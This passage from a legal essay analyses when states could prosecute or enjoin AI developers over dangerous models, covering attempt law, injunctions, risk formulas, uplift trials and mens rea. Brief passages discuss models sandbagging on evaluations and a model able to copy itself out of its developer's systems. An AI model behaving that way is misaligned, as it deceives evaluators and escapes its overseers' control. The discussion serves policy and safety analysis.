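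The developer's conduct is also poor evidence of a criminal purpose, because thousands of engineers train models for innocent reasons. Few people would have an innocent reason to leave a block of wood in a pan of turpentine, surrounded by packing material. A New Zealand court, quoted in an Oxford University Press textbook update (2018), said that clear proof of intent cannot turn mere preparation into an attempt, but that a known plan makes it easier to tell which of the two an act is. An ordinary developer has no criminal plan that could help a court make that distinction.

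The Model Penal Code's law of attempt has one provision that might cover a developer who does not have the purpose of killing anyone. For crimes defined by a result, such as murder, it is enough to act "with the belief that it will cause such result". This could cover a developer who published a model's weights while convinced that people would die as a result. But a developer who has read a worrying test report usually believes only that people might die, which is recklessness and not enough for an attempt.

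### When a stranger makes the final choice

The strangers could decide not to kill anyone, although the table treats them almost as the founder's instruments. Criminal law usually holds adults responsible for their own choices, which limits how far it will hold someone else responsible for a harm because they supplied the means.

Courts are most willing to disregard the stranger's choice when the supplier has tried to bring it about. Even then, they may convict the supplier of an offence other than attempt. In *Commonwealth v. Hamel* (2001), the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld a prison inmate's convictions for soliciting the murders of four people but reversed the convictions for attempting to murder them. The Model Penal Code is harsher because it treats conduct designed to aid another person's crime as an attempt even if that person never attempts the crime. English prosecutors would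 charge the founder who intended murder with assisting a crime.

Knowledge of a particular person's plan has sometimes been enough for liability. Holmes mentioned in *Peaslee* that Massachusetts judges had convicted a landlord for letting a house with intent that the tenant use it for prostitution, although "intent" seemed to mean only that the landlord knew the tenant's plan. A developer would be in a similar position if it sold access to a customer who had described a planned attack, but not if it sold access to a million customers knowing from statistics that a few were probably dangerous, because it could not identify them.

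The legal philosophers Andrew von Hirsch and Andrew Simester ask when it is fair to hold one person responsible for what another later chooses to do. They argue that the first person must be involved in the choice in a way that endorses it, for example by urging the other on, and that making the choice possible or more likely is not enough. Otherwise the law would make each of us responsible for the worst thing that anyone might do with what we say or sell. On this view, a developer could share the blame for a poisoning if it had advertised its model on a forum for poisoners, but not merely because it had sold the model to the general public.

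One reply is that the stranger's crime and the developer's carelessness are separate wrongs. The owner who leaves a gun in a parked car is at fault for failing to take a precaution, whether or not anyone steals it. An offence for AI developers could likewise punish a failure to test a model or guard its weights. Prosecutors would not have to call the developer a would-be murderer or connect the developer to any stranger. But the offence would have to carry a much lower sentence than murder, and a legislature would have to say what precautions it expects.

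A developer also cannot use a stranger's free choice as a defence if no stranger was involved. A misaligned model might, for instance, attack a computer system while carrying out an ordinary task. The law does not treat a model as a responsible person who could take the blame, so the objection about intervening choices no longer applies, and the harm looks more like a fire spreading from a badly kept furnace. Internal use, which seems far from harm when the worry is misuse by customers, may then be close to it.

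### Crimes of preparation

Legislatures sometimes decide that the law of attempt applies too late, and punish preparation itself. Section 5 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2006* does this, and the Act's official notes explain the gap it filled. An attempt required more than mere preparation, a conspiracy required an agreement, and both required a specific intended offence. Someone who acted alone and had not yet chosen a target could escape liability for either.

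Section 5 covers "any conduct in preparation" for acts of terrorism, whether the person intends to commit them or to help someone else do so. The prosecution does not have to identify a particular planned attack, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Under such a rule, almost no preparatory step is too early to count, and even renting a garage could be enough.

The section 5 offence requires an intention to commit terrorism or to assist it. The murderous founder could be guilty on the day he ordered his first computer chips, if his aims were political or ideological enough to count as terrorism. The founder who wanted to sell homework help could not be guilty, however dangerous his model or careless its release. An offence like this greatly extends the law's reach, but only against malicious developers, who are rare.

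Under another offence in the same Act, a person who distributes or sells a terrorist publication can be guilty without intending to encourage terrorism or help someone prepare for it, if they are reckless about whether it will. The offence covers only a narrow class of material. A bomb-making manual written for terrorists would qualify, but a chemistry textbook would not, even if a terrorist found it useful. A court can infer less from the supply of more ordinary things, and a general-purpose model is much more like the textbook than the manual.

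The Law Commission opposes a general offence of preparing to commit crimes. It would not punish a man for attempted murder merely because he had bought a knife to use on someone several days later. But it accepts specific preparation offences where a particular danger requires them. Parliament took this approach after *Geddes*, when it made trespassing with intent to commit a sexual offence a crime in itself.

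The Commission once hoped to reform the general law too, by splitting attempt into an offence of trying and an offence of "criminal preparation". Most of those it consulted disagreed, including judges and the Crown Prosecution Service, and in 2009 it dropped the idea. It also rejected an academic's proposal for a broader offence that would have applied to anyone with a settled criminal intention who had done something towards carrying it out. It endorsed one argument that is useful for AI, which is that a legislature writing an offence for a specific kind of preparation has a defined harm in view and can investigate whether the offence is necessary. A legislature could do this for "preparing to release a model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon", but not for "preparing to release a dangerous model", because the second offence doesn't define the harm.

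### Stopping a danger by injunction

Civil courts face less of this difficulty because they can stop conduct without blaming anyone for it. They can issue an anticipatory injunction, an order that forbids something before it causes harm. A well-known American example is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), in which the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order closing a chemical waste site.

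The company had buried drums of waste in trenches, partly within the village and above an abandoned coal mine. The waste included cyanide, arsenic and toxic industrial chemicals called PCBs. Experts for the village testified that the ground would sink, that chemicals could escape into the water, and that some of them might explode or catch fire. The company's experts agreed that the ground would sink but said the sinking would be shallow and engineers could repair it. They disputed the other dangers. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site, dig up the waste and take it away.

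The supreme court said that a judge may stop an activity before it causes a nuisance, meaning a serious interference with other people's land or with the public's health and safety, if the nuisance is "highly probable". An uncertain possibility would not be enough.

The company also pointed to its permits from the state environmental agency, but these didn't help because the agency had relied on data the company had collected, which turned out to be wrong. A court asked to stop the release of an AI model could face the same problem, since the evidence that a model is safe often comes from its developer.

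An injunction suits the ordinary developer better than a prosecution for attempt, because the state does not have to prove that the developer intended an epidemic, and the order needs to last only as long as the danger. But it is harder to show that harm is probable. At Wilsonville, trucks had already spilled chemicals in the main street and residents had complained of burning eyes, so the site was a nuisance before anyone predicted an explosion. An unreleased model produces no such early signs. The state would have to persuade a judge that an attack was highly probable, even though a very dangerous release might carry only a small chance of one.

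Justice Ryan agreed with the result in Wilsonville but not with the majority's standard. According to LexPlug's *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc*, he argued in his concurring opinion that a court should require a lower probability of harm when the threatened harm is more serious. Under that rule, a court could stop the release of a model with, say, a one in fifty chance of contributing to thousands of deaths, which the majority's standard, read literally, would not allow.

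Other American courts are stricter than either. The law firm Axley reports in *Appeals Court Addresses Anticipated Nuisance Claim in Frac Sand Case* that Wisconsin judges will intervene only if a nuisance will "necessarily result". An AI release is unlikely to meet this requirement, because there is nearly always a chance that nobody will misuse the model. Ryan's approach is therefore the only one of the three that is much use against a capability nobody has yet misused, although it leaves judges to decide how likely harm must be before they intervene.

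Releasing a model is also harder to reverse than burying chemical waste. The Illinois court could order the company to dig up the drums, even though the federal environmental agency warned that digging might cause leaks and fires. No court can retrieve the copies of a published model, so an injunction against releasing weights achieves almost nothing unless it comes before the release.

### The last point of control

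Several American AI bills use imminence, or closeness in time, as their test of proximity. This test works badly for models with published weights. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in January and a stranger uses the model in an attack eighteen months later. The attack is not imminent in January, and by the time it is, the developer can no longer do anything about it.

An alternative test is whether anyone could still stop the harm if the state waited any longer. Some international lawyers argue similarly that a state may strike first in self-defence at its last chance to defend itself effectively. For AI, this test would let the state act just before the developer's last act instead of just after it. The state could also wait longer before restricting online access, which a developer can withdraw, than before restricting the publication of weights.

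Critics can fairly object that this removes the limit proximity was supposed to set. Someone who is worried enough can see almost any step as the last chance to prevent harm. If thieves might steal the weights, the last safe moment comes before training ends. If a rival could copy the training method, it comes before the researchers publish their paper, and if smugglers could move the chips, it comes before the factory ships them. Governments that are less able to prevent harm at later stages would also gain more power to intervene early. A government with poor police and no controls on laboratory supplies could always say that it had to act earlier because it might be unable to stop the harm later.

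The test is also ambiguous. It could mean the last point at which anyone can stop the harm, or the last point at which the developer can. On the first reading, releasing the weights usually doesn't meet the test, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and suppliers or police may notice. The second reading is too broad, because it would also cover a shop that sells kitchen knives and can't control how they are used after the sale.

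A workable version has to borrow from both readings. The state should have to name the harm it fears and show that the developer is about to give up control for good and that later safeguards would probably fail. The third requirement matters most. It would exempt the knife shop, because police and courts deal with stabbings fairly well. It would also exempt a model whose instructions were useless without a chemical that the government already controlled. The case for intervention would be stronger if a model helped with a weapon made from ordinary supplies. If tests showed that a model could copy itself out of the developer's computers, the state would need to apply these requirements before the developer started using it internally.

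Even this version addresses only when the state should act. It does not specify how likely or how serious the harm must be, so it can replace imminence but not dangerousness. It also supports an injunction much better than a conviction, because the developer can still change its mind just before release, and a court order prevents the release while leaving that choice open. The state should not be able to punish the developer until the developer has released the model or defied the order.

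## Dangerousness, or how likely and how grave the harm must be

Even when a state has its last chance to stop a developer, it needs to know whether the danger is great enough to justify doing so. It has to weigh likelihood and gravity together, because a small chance of an epidemic might justify stopping a developer when the same chance of a bruise would not.

Laws differ in how much danger they require. If a law requires concrete danger, as Italy's new AI offence does, a prosecutor has to prove that the particular model, as it was kept or released, raised the chance of grave harm. An abstract offence would presume the danger from the type of model, for instance from a high score on a virology test. The weakest standard requires only that the harm can't be ruled out, which would let a state restrict almost anything, including a university biology course.

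### Unloaded guns and harmless powder

A man points a gun at his rival and pulls the trigger, not knowing that his wife has taken out the bullets. A drug dealer pays for heroin, but the seller cheats him and gives him harmless white powder. Lawyers call these impossible attempts. H2O's *Impossibility*, part of an online casebook, uses the unloaded gun to raise the question of why the law punishes failed attempts at all.

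If the law punishes attempts because they are dangerous, the dealer with the powder should go free. According to Yeager's *Decoding the Impossibility Defense*, the first official ruling that impossible attempts are not crimes came in 1864. He says the thinking behind it was that someone whose antisocial tendencies pose no appreciable risk of harm is not a criminal.

The Model Penal Code's drafters disagreed. Their commentary, quoted in *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, distinguishes dangerous conduct from a dangerous person and states that "the proper focus of attention is the actor's disposition". The man with the empty gun has shown that he is willing to kill, and next time he may make sure the gun is loaded. Most American states have abolished the impossibility defence by statute, and English law also allows convictions for impossible attempts.

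Some cases still make this approach look odd. *§ 27.07 Defense*, from the same treatise, mentions a person who tries to sink a battleship with a pop-gun. An objectivist, who judges conduct by the danger it presents, would not punish him, because anyone of normal understanding could see that the shot is harmless.

The gunman and the dealer are still blameworthy without the danger, because each meant to commit a crime. An ordinary AI developer has no such purpose, so if its model's advice on weapons would never work, it has done nothing more than own some software. A developer that wrongly believed its model was dangerous and released it anyway would have shown a bad attitude to risk, but nothing comparable to the gunman's willingness to kill. The case for requiring real danger is therefore stronger for AI developers than for people who attempt crimes.

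It is also harder to tell whether an AI model is really dangerous. Anyone can see that a pop-gun won't sink a battleship, but a model that gives fluent, useless instructions looks much like one whose instructions work, so a court would have to rely on measurements.

### A formula for added harm

One way to measure a model's danger is to estimate how many more people would die each year, on average, because of it:

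added expected deaths per year = A × F × (p₁ − p₀) × D

A is the number of attempted attacks each year, and F is the share of attackers whom the safeguards fail to stop from using the model. The chance that an attempt succeeds is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it. D is the number of deaths in a successful attack.

In an invented example, twenty people a year attempt a biological attack, and the safeguards fail to stop 10% of them from using the model. The model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds an expected 20 × 0.1 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 40 deaths a year. Without any safeguards, all twenty could use the model, and it would add 400.

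The figure of 40 deaths a year is a long-run average. These figures imply one extra successful attack about every 250 years, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that the model was safe.

The formula uses the difference between the two chances instead of the uplift ratio U (3 here), because the ratio can make a very small rise look large.

| Change to the example | Added expected deaths a year |
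|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Safeguards stop nobody | 400 |
| 2 attempts a year instead of 20 | 4 |
| Chance of success rises only to 0.15% | 10 |
| A successful attack kills 1 million people | 4,000 |

Nobody knows any of these numbers well. If each of the four quantities in the multiplication could be three times too high or too low, the true answer could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 3,240 deaths a year. A regulator who thought 10 deaths a year was the most the public should accept could not tell whether the model was above or below that limit.

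The formula also assumes that the model does not change how many people try. If the model encouraged someone who would not otherwise have tried, that person's full 0.3% chance of success would count, instead of the 0.2-point rise. The formula does not subtract the lives that the model might save by helping vaccine researchers, either.

### How many people try, and how many get through

There is little public evidence about A. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists who used them "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This suggests the number of attempts may not be zero. But a company can count only the users it detects, and work that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose.

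Estimates of F can go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how researchers repeatedly tested models from ten developers over about a month, using 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. Most models' scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to 57%. This happened long after launch, so a launch-day safety report could not have recorded it. The change was in harmless answers, but it shows that a developer can strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards after release.

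Refusing a prompt also may not stop an attacker, who can rephrase the question or switch to another model. Once the weights are public, F is close to 1 for anyone with the skill to remove the safeguards.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance, using safe materials, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells,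 assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Only four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded against 55.3% of the others. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures they didn't finish. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a wide 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

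The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished in either group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

If these multipliers applied to the invented example, where the chance of success without AI was 0.1%, the central estimate would be about 8 added deaths a year. The range would run from 32 added deaths to 5 fewer, because the data are also consistent with AI making people slightly worse at the tasks.

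Even this calculation treats a laboratory task as a whole attack. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Developers have also released much stronger models since mid-2025. Still, the trial tested whether people could do more with AI, which comes closer to measuring danger than a written exam does.

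### Hacking skill seven months ahead of schedule

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills a big advance and a serious danger. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on Mythos. It combines scores from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure the ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It finds that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, also reports a significant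 improvement, measured on simulated attacks with many steps.

It is less clear how much better the model was than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

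This is strong evidence of capability but weaker evidence of danger. Several of the tests give the model a description of the flaw, and one switches off standard defences. Outside the tests, defenders can use the same model to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, companies would have to patch their software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. The danger therefore depends partly on how quickly companies install updates, which no test of a model can measure.

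### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, defines two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

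Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came to the same conclusions.

Anthropic was not sure that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, but assumed it had as a precaution. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a virology exam that includes images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. But biologists who worked with it gave it a median uplift score of only 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Its plans sometimes contained order-of-magnitude errors, and users who didn't know how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to carry mistakes forward.

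Both thresholds describe capability. To assess the danger, Anthropic also considered its safeguards, and concluded that the remaining risk of catastrophe was "low, but still not negligible". The same trained model is available to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, which blocks high-risk biology requests, and to vetted scientists as Mythos 5.1, with some of those blocks relaxed. Mythos 5.1 would therefore be more dangerous than Fable 5.1 in the hands of the same customer, even though their underlying capability is the same.

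A law that equated danger with reaching CB-1 would miss this difference. It would also treat Anthropic's cautious assumption as close to an admission that its model is dangerous, which would give other developers who are unsure about their models a reason to assume they have not reached CB-1.

A company can also change its own thresholds. CB-2 used to cover significant help to would-be attackers in general, but in 2026 Anthropic narrowed it to replacing scarce expertise. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new version strictly harder to reach. In June, Anthropic decided that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had not crossed it, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It added that without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, which seems close to the old definition.

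Outsiders have trouble checking these decisions. In an independent review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that it depended on tests that require a lot of human work. A court could not easily repeat those tests. When Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. He also doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

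### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that 2% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but gives a false alarm for 10% of the harmless ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dangerous models | 18 | 2 |
| 980 harmless models | 98 | 882 |

Of the 116 models that test positive, only 18 (about 16%) are dangerous. The test is fairly accurate, but harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by so much that most positive results are false.

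A 16% chance falls far short of both proof beyond reasonable doubt and the usual civil standard of more likely than not. It could still justify a few weeks' delay for further testing, especially under Justice Ryan's approach of accepting a lower probability when the threatened harm is graver. If a second test with the same error rates were also positive, the chance of danger would rise to about 62%, assuming the two tests' errors are unrelated. That assumption is doubtful, because a model's fluency could inflate its scores on two written exams in the same way.

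The starting figure of 2% matters as much as the quality of the test. Among frontier models whose predecessors came close to a threshold, perhaps 30% would be dangerous, and the same positive result would then mean a 79% chance of danger. This is a good reason to concentrate testing on frontier models, where a positive result is more likely to be correct.

False alarms do harm even when nobody goes to court. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. Filters on customers' requests have the same base-rate problem as tests of models. Very few people who ask about viruses are planning an attack, so most of the people blocked by even a good filter will be students and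 researchers.

### Capabilities that tests miss

A test shows what a model did for one group of testers, and someone more skilled or patient might get more out of it. AI researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, although photographs of their cells might have helped. Hong and colleagues suspect that a four-hour training course was not enough to teach people to use the models well. However, those who used AI more were no better at growing cells.

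Refusals can also hide an ability. Anthropic found that its models scored lower on some weapons tests because they declined to answer, so it ran those tests on a version without the usual safety training, though even that version occasionally refused. Models can also perform better with extra help. On an RNA sequence design task, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when researchers gave it more time and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts.

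A low score shows only the minimum a model can do, and its actual capability may be much higher. If a law made duties depend on test results, it would have to specify how hard the developer must try to elicit the capability. Otherwise a developer could escape those duties by testing badly.

A model may also recognise a test of dangerous skills and perform worse on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Its engineers wrote that software on purpose, but training could produce sandbagging in a model without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

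Negative results would be less reassuring if dangerous models could recognise a test and hide their ability. In the example of 1,000 models, only 2 of the 884 with a negative result were dangerous, or about 0.2%. If half of the dangerous models hid their ability, the test would miss 11 of them instead of 2, and the share would rise to about 1.2%. The increase would probably be largest among the most capable models, which a regulator most needs to test.

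### Compared with what?

The value of p₀ depends on what an attacker could use instead of the new model. In the laboratory trial, the comparison group had no AI, and the researchers blocked even AI summaries in search results. Few real attackers now face that restriction. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer think powerful AI hacking abilities can be kept out of the wrong hands.

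The choice can greatly change the answer. In the invented example, the new model raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, which added 40 deaths a year. If attackers could already download a model that gave them a 0.25% chance of success, the new one would add only 10 deaths a year.

Comparing a model with those already available makes sense when a regulator is deciding whether to block one release. A ban that leaves attackers almost as capable as before burdens the developer and its customers while protecting hardly anyone. But comparing each new model only with existing ones would let danger build up in small steps. Suppose a regulator blocks only models that add more than 10 expected deaths a year, and five companies in turn release models that each add 8. The regulator would approve all five, and together they would add 40 expected deaths a year.

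The comparison with no AI would catch this, but it would also hold the fifth company responsible for danger that the other four created. A legislature could compare today's risk with the risk in a world without AI to decide whether a kind of capability needs any rules, such as security standards for every developer or controls on laboratory supplies. It could then compare a new model with existing ones to decide whether to block its release.

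If other developers will catch up with a model in seven months, blocking it prevents at most seven months of added harm, or about 23 deaths in the example that began with 40 deaths a year. The delay may be well worth it if defenders use the time to prepare, as the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview could.

A developer might also try to get permission for a dangerous model by first releasing one nearly as dangerous, so that the second looks almost harmless by comparison. To prevent this, the law would have to leave a developer's own earlier releases out of the comparison.

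## Mens rea, or what a developer must know or intend

Mens rea is the mental state that a crime requires, and it can differ between two developers that release equally dangerous models. One may have read a report from its own testers warning that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, while the other may have tested carefully and found nothing wrong. The state has the same reason to take both models off the market, but this difference gives it much better grounds for punishing the developer that read the warning.

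### Four levels of fault

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* defines four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A crime can require different levels for different parts. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of it, but knows that a result will follow only if they are aware that it is "practically certain". A developer may therefore know that its model can help someone build a weapon and still be only reckless about whether anyone will die.

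Suppose this developer publishes the model's weights anyway because it hopes to win customers for its coding tools. The table applies each level to the deaths that might follow.

| Level | What the Code requires | The developer that published the flagged model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing death is the person's conscious object | No. It wanted customers. |
| Knowledge | Awareness that death is practically certain | Almost certainly not, since the report described a chance. |
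| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act | Probably, if it had no good reason to publish and ignored obvious precautions. |
| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk, in a gross departure from reasonable care | Yes, if it was reckless, because proof of a higher level also satisfies a lower one. This level matters more for a developer that never read the report. |

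Negligence under the Code, like gross negligence in Italian law, is much worse than the ordinary carelessness that leads to a claim for damages.

Most of the argument in court would be about recklessness. The Code gives no figure for a "substantial" risk. In the earlier invented example, the model added a 0.4% chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Almost anyone would call a pilot reckless for accepting even a 0.4% chance of crashing into a city in order to land ten minutes early.

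Unlike the pilot, the developer may have a good excuse. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's chief drafter, who wrote that someone serving a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may take even a substantial risk without being reckless. The developer could point to the scientists and programmers who would use its model. But a surgeon's patient stands to gain from the operation and has normally agreed to it, unlike the people an epidemic would kill. The developer would also have to justify publishing the weights when selling access with safeguards would have given most customers the same benefits at less risk.

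The wording of an offence can make this argument unnecessary. Under the Code, a word such as "knowingly" normally applies to every part of the offence, and if a statute mentions no mental state, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness. For a crime of "knowingly releasing a model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon", prosecutors would have to prove that the developer knew the model gave such help, which they could do with the test report, but not that the developer knew of any death.

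### Why attempt needs purpose and endangerment does not

The notes in the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) describe the mens rea of attempt as purpose, with two exceptions. The first concerns a belief that the conduct will cause the prohibited result, and could apply to a developer convinced that people would die. The second concerns surrounding circumstances, such as the victim's age, for which attempt requires only the same level of fault as the completed crime.

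Attempt crimes require purpose partly because attempting something means trying to do it. Purpose also makes up for the missing harm, because the defendant's plan connects the act to a death that did not happen. If recklessness were enough, a driver who raced home through a crowded town could be guilty of attempted manslaughter although she had never wanted to hit anyone. Colorado is an exception, because its supreme court accepted a crime of attempted reckless manslaughter in *People v. Thomas* (1986), a case about a man who had shot someone.

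Most American states deal with reckless drivers through an endangerment offence. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to act recklessly in a way that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury. Pennsylvania's statute, *Recklessly endangering another person*, has nearly identical wording. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant wanted anyone to be hurt, so the offence could in principle apply to an ordinary AI developer.

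Publishing the weights would count as conduct. Leaving them on a badly secured server is harder to charge, because the Code punishes a failure to act only if the offence covers omissions or another law imposes a duty to act. The prosecutor would also need to show danger. The words "may place" suggest that a possibility is enough, but Pennsylvania's Superior Court held in *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978) that the danger must be real, not merely apparent. A developer could use that ruling to argue that its model's instructions would never have worked.

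The danger must also be of death or serious bodily injury. Open Casebook's *Appendix* defines serious bodily injury as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death, permanent disfigurement, or the long-term loss of a bodily function. The offence would therefore not cover a model that could help criminals empty bank accounts, although one that could help them shut down a hospital might be covered.

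The offence was written for people who endanger others directly, such as by firing guns or driving dangerously. A court might find that publishing a model endangers nobody until a stranger decides to use it. The statute does not require the danger to be direct, but a judge could reasonably want clearer wording before convicting a software company. The penalty is also too small for the worst cases. Pennsylvania's maximum is two years in prison, whether the defendant endangered one person or 10,000.

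New York's more serious version of the offence, *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* (New York State Senate), carries up to seven years in prison. The defendant must recklessly create a grave risk of death and show "a depraved indifference to human life". The state's highest court has made depraved indifference hard to prove. In *People v. Feingold* (2006), a man tried to kill himself by filling his twelfth-floor apartment with gas, which exploded and wrecked his neighbours' homes. The court reduced his conviction to the lesser offence because the trial judge had found him reckless but not depravedly indifferent. A developer that had spent millions on safeguards, even inadequate ones, would have a much stronger defence than he did.

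### Helping with a crime that may never happen

A prosecutor could instead accuse the developer of helping the attacker. England's Serious Crime Act 2007 allows this even if the attacker never acts. Section 44 covers a person who intends to encourage or assist a crime. Section 45 requires only a belief that the act will do so, as when someone lends a ladder to a burglar. Section 46 covers a person who believes that at least one of several crimes will be committed but does not know which, such as a driver who takes armed men to a house without knowing whether they plan robbery or murder.

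Section 46 comes closest to the position of an AI developer, which cannot know what its customers will do. But the developer must believe that a crime will be committed, and the test report said only that one might be. Under the Act, it is enough to believe that a crime will be committed if certain conditions are met. A prosecutor could try to stretch this to cover a developer who believed that any terrorist who got the model would use it. That reading would also cover the seller of almost any useful tool, so a court would probably resist it. The developer could also argue that releasing the model was reasonable in the circumstances.

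The developer of a very popular model may be certain that some customer will use it to commit a crime, such as sending a fraudulent email. Section 46, read literally, might then apply to fraud but not to the rarer and much graver crimes that worry governments. The developer would have to rely on the defence of acting reasonably, as telephone companies would.

New York's offence of criminal facilitation requires less certainty. The defendant need only have believed it "probable" that they were helping someone who intended to commit a crime. But the help must have aided that person in committing a felony, so prosecutors cannot use the offence before the harm occurs. English prosecutors can act earlier, but they have to prove a firmer belief.

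### Whether it is enough to know that some users are dangerous

American civil courts have closely examined the liability of companies that serve millions of people and know that some of them are criminals. The main case on terrorism is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. The family alleged that the companies had knowingly let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms for years, and that their algorithms had recommended its videos.

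The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in a particular wrong, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The companies had treated the group much like any other user and had not removed it, but the family could identify no legal duty to do so. The Court also explained that strong evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker assistance, and vice versa. In *Halberstam v. Welch*, the older case the Court used as a guide, a woman was held liable for a murder her partner committed during a burglary. She had not known about the murder in advance, but she had kept the books for his burglary business for years.

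Three years later the Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices that its customers were sharing music illegally (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Over two years Cox cut off 32 customers for repeated copying and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

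The Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. Seven justices held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service was tailored to it, with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have kept a wider rule, under which a court can infer intent if the provider is substantially certain that infringement will follow. They thought Cox lacked such certainty because a notice identified an internet connection, not the person using it.

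An ordinary AI developer would probably not be liable under either decision, because it has not encouraged attacks and a general-purpose model has many lawful uses. A developer that trained a model specifically to design nerve agents and advertised it to poisoners would be in a different position. Neither decision could support action before harm, since both kinds of liability require somebody to have committed the wrong.

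The comparison is weaker when a developer sells access to a model and watches how people use it. Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. The maker of a video recorder loses contact with it after the sale, but a service provider can stop serving a customer once it learns what that customer is doing. An AI developer may know far more than Cox did, because a customer can type an entire plan into the model. If the developer reads the plan and keeps the account open, Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox no longer applies. The model also composes the answer, whereas Twitter's algorithms passed on videos that other people had made.

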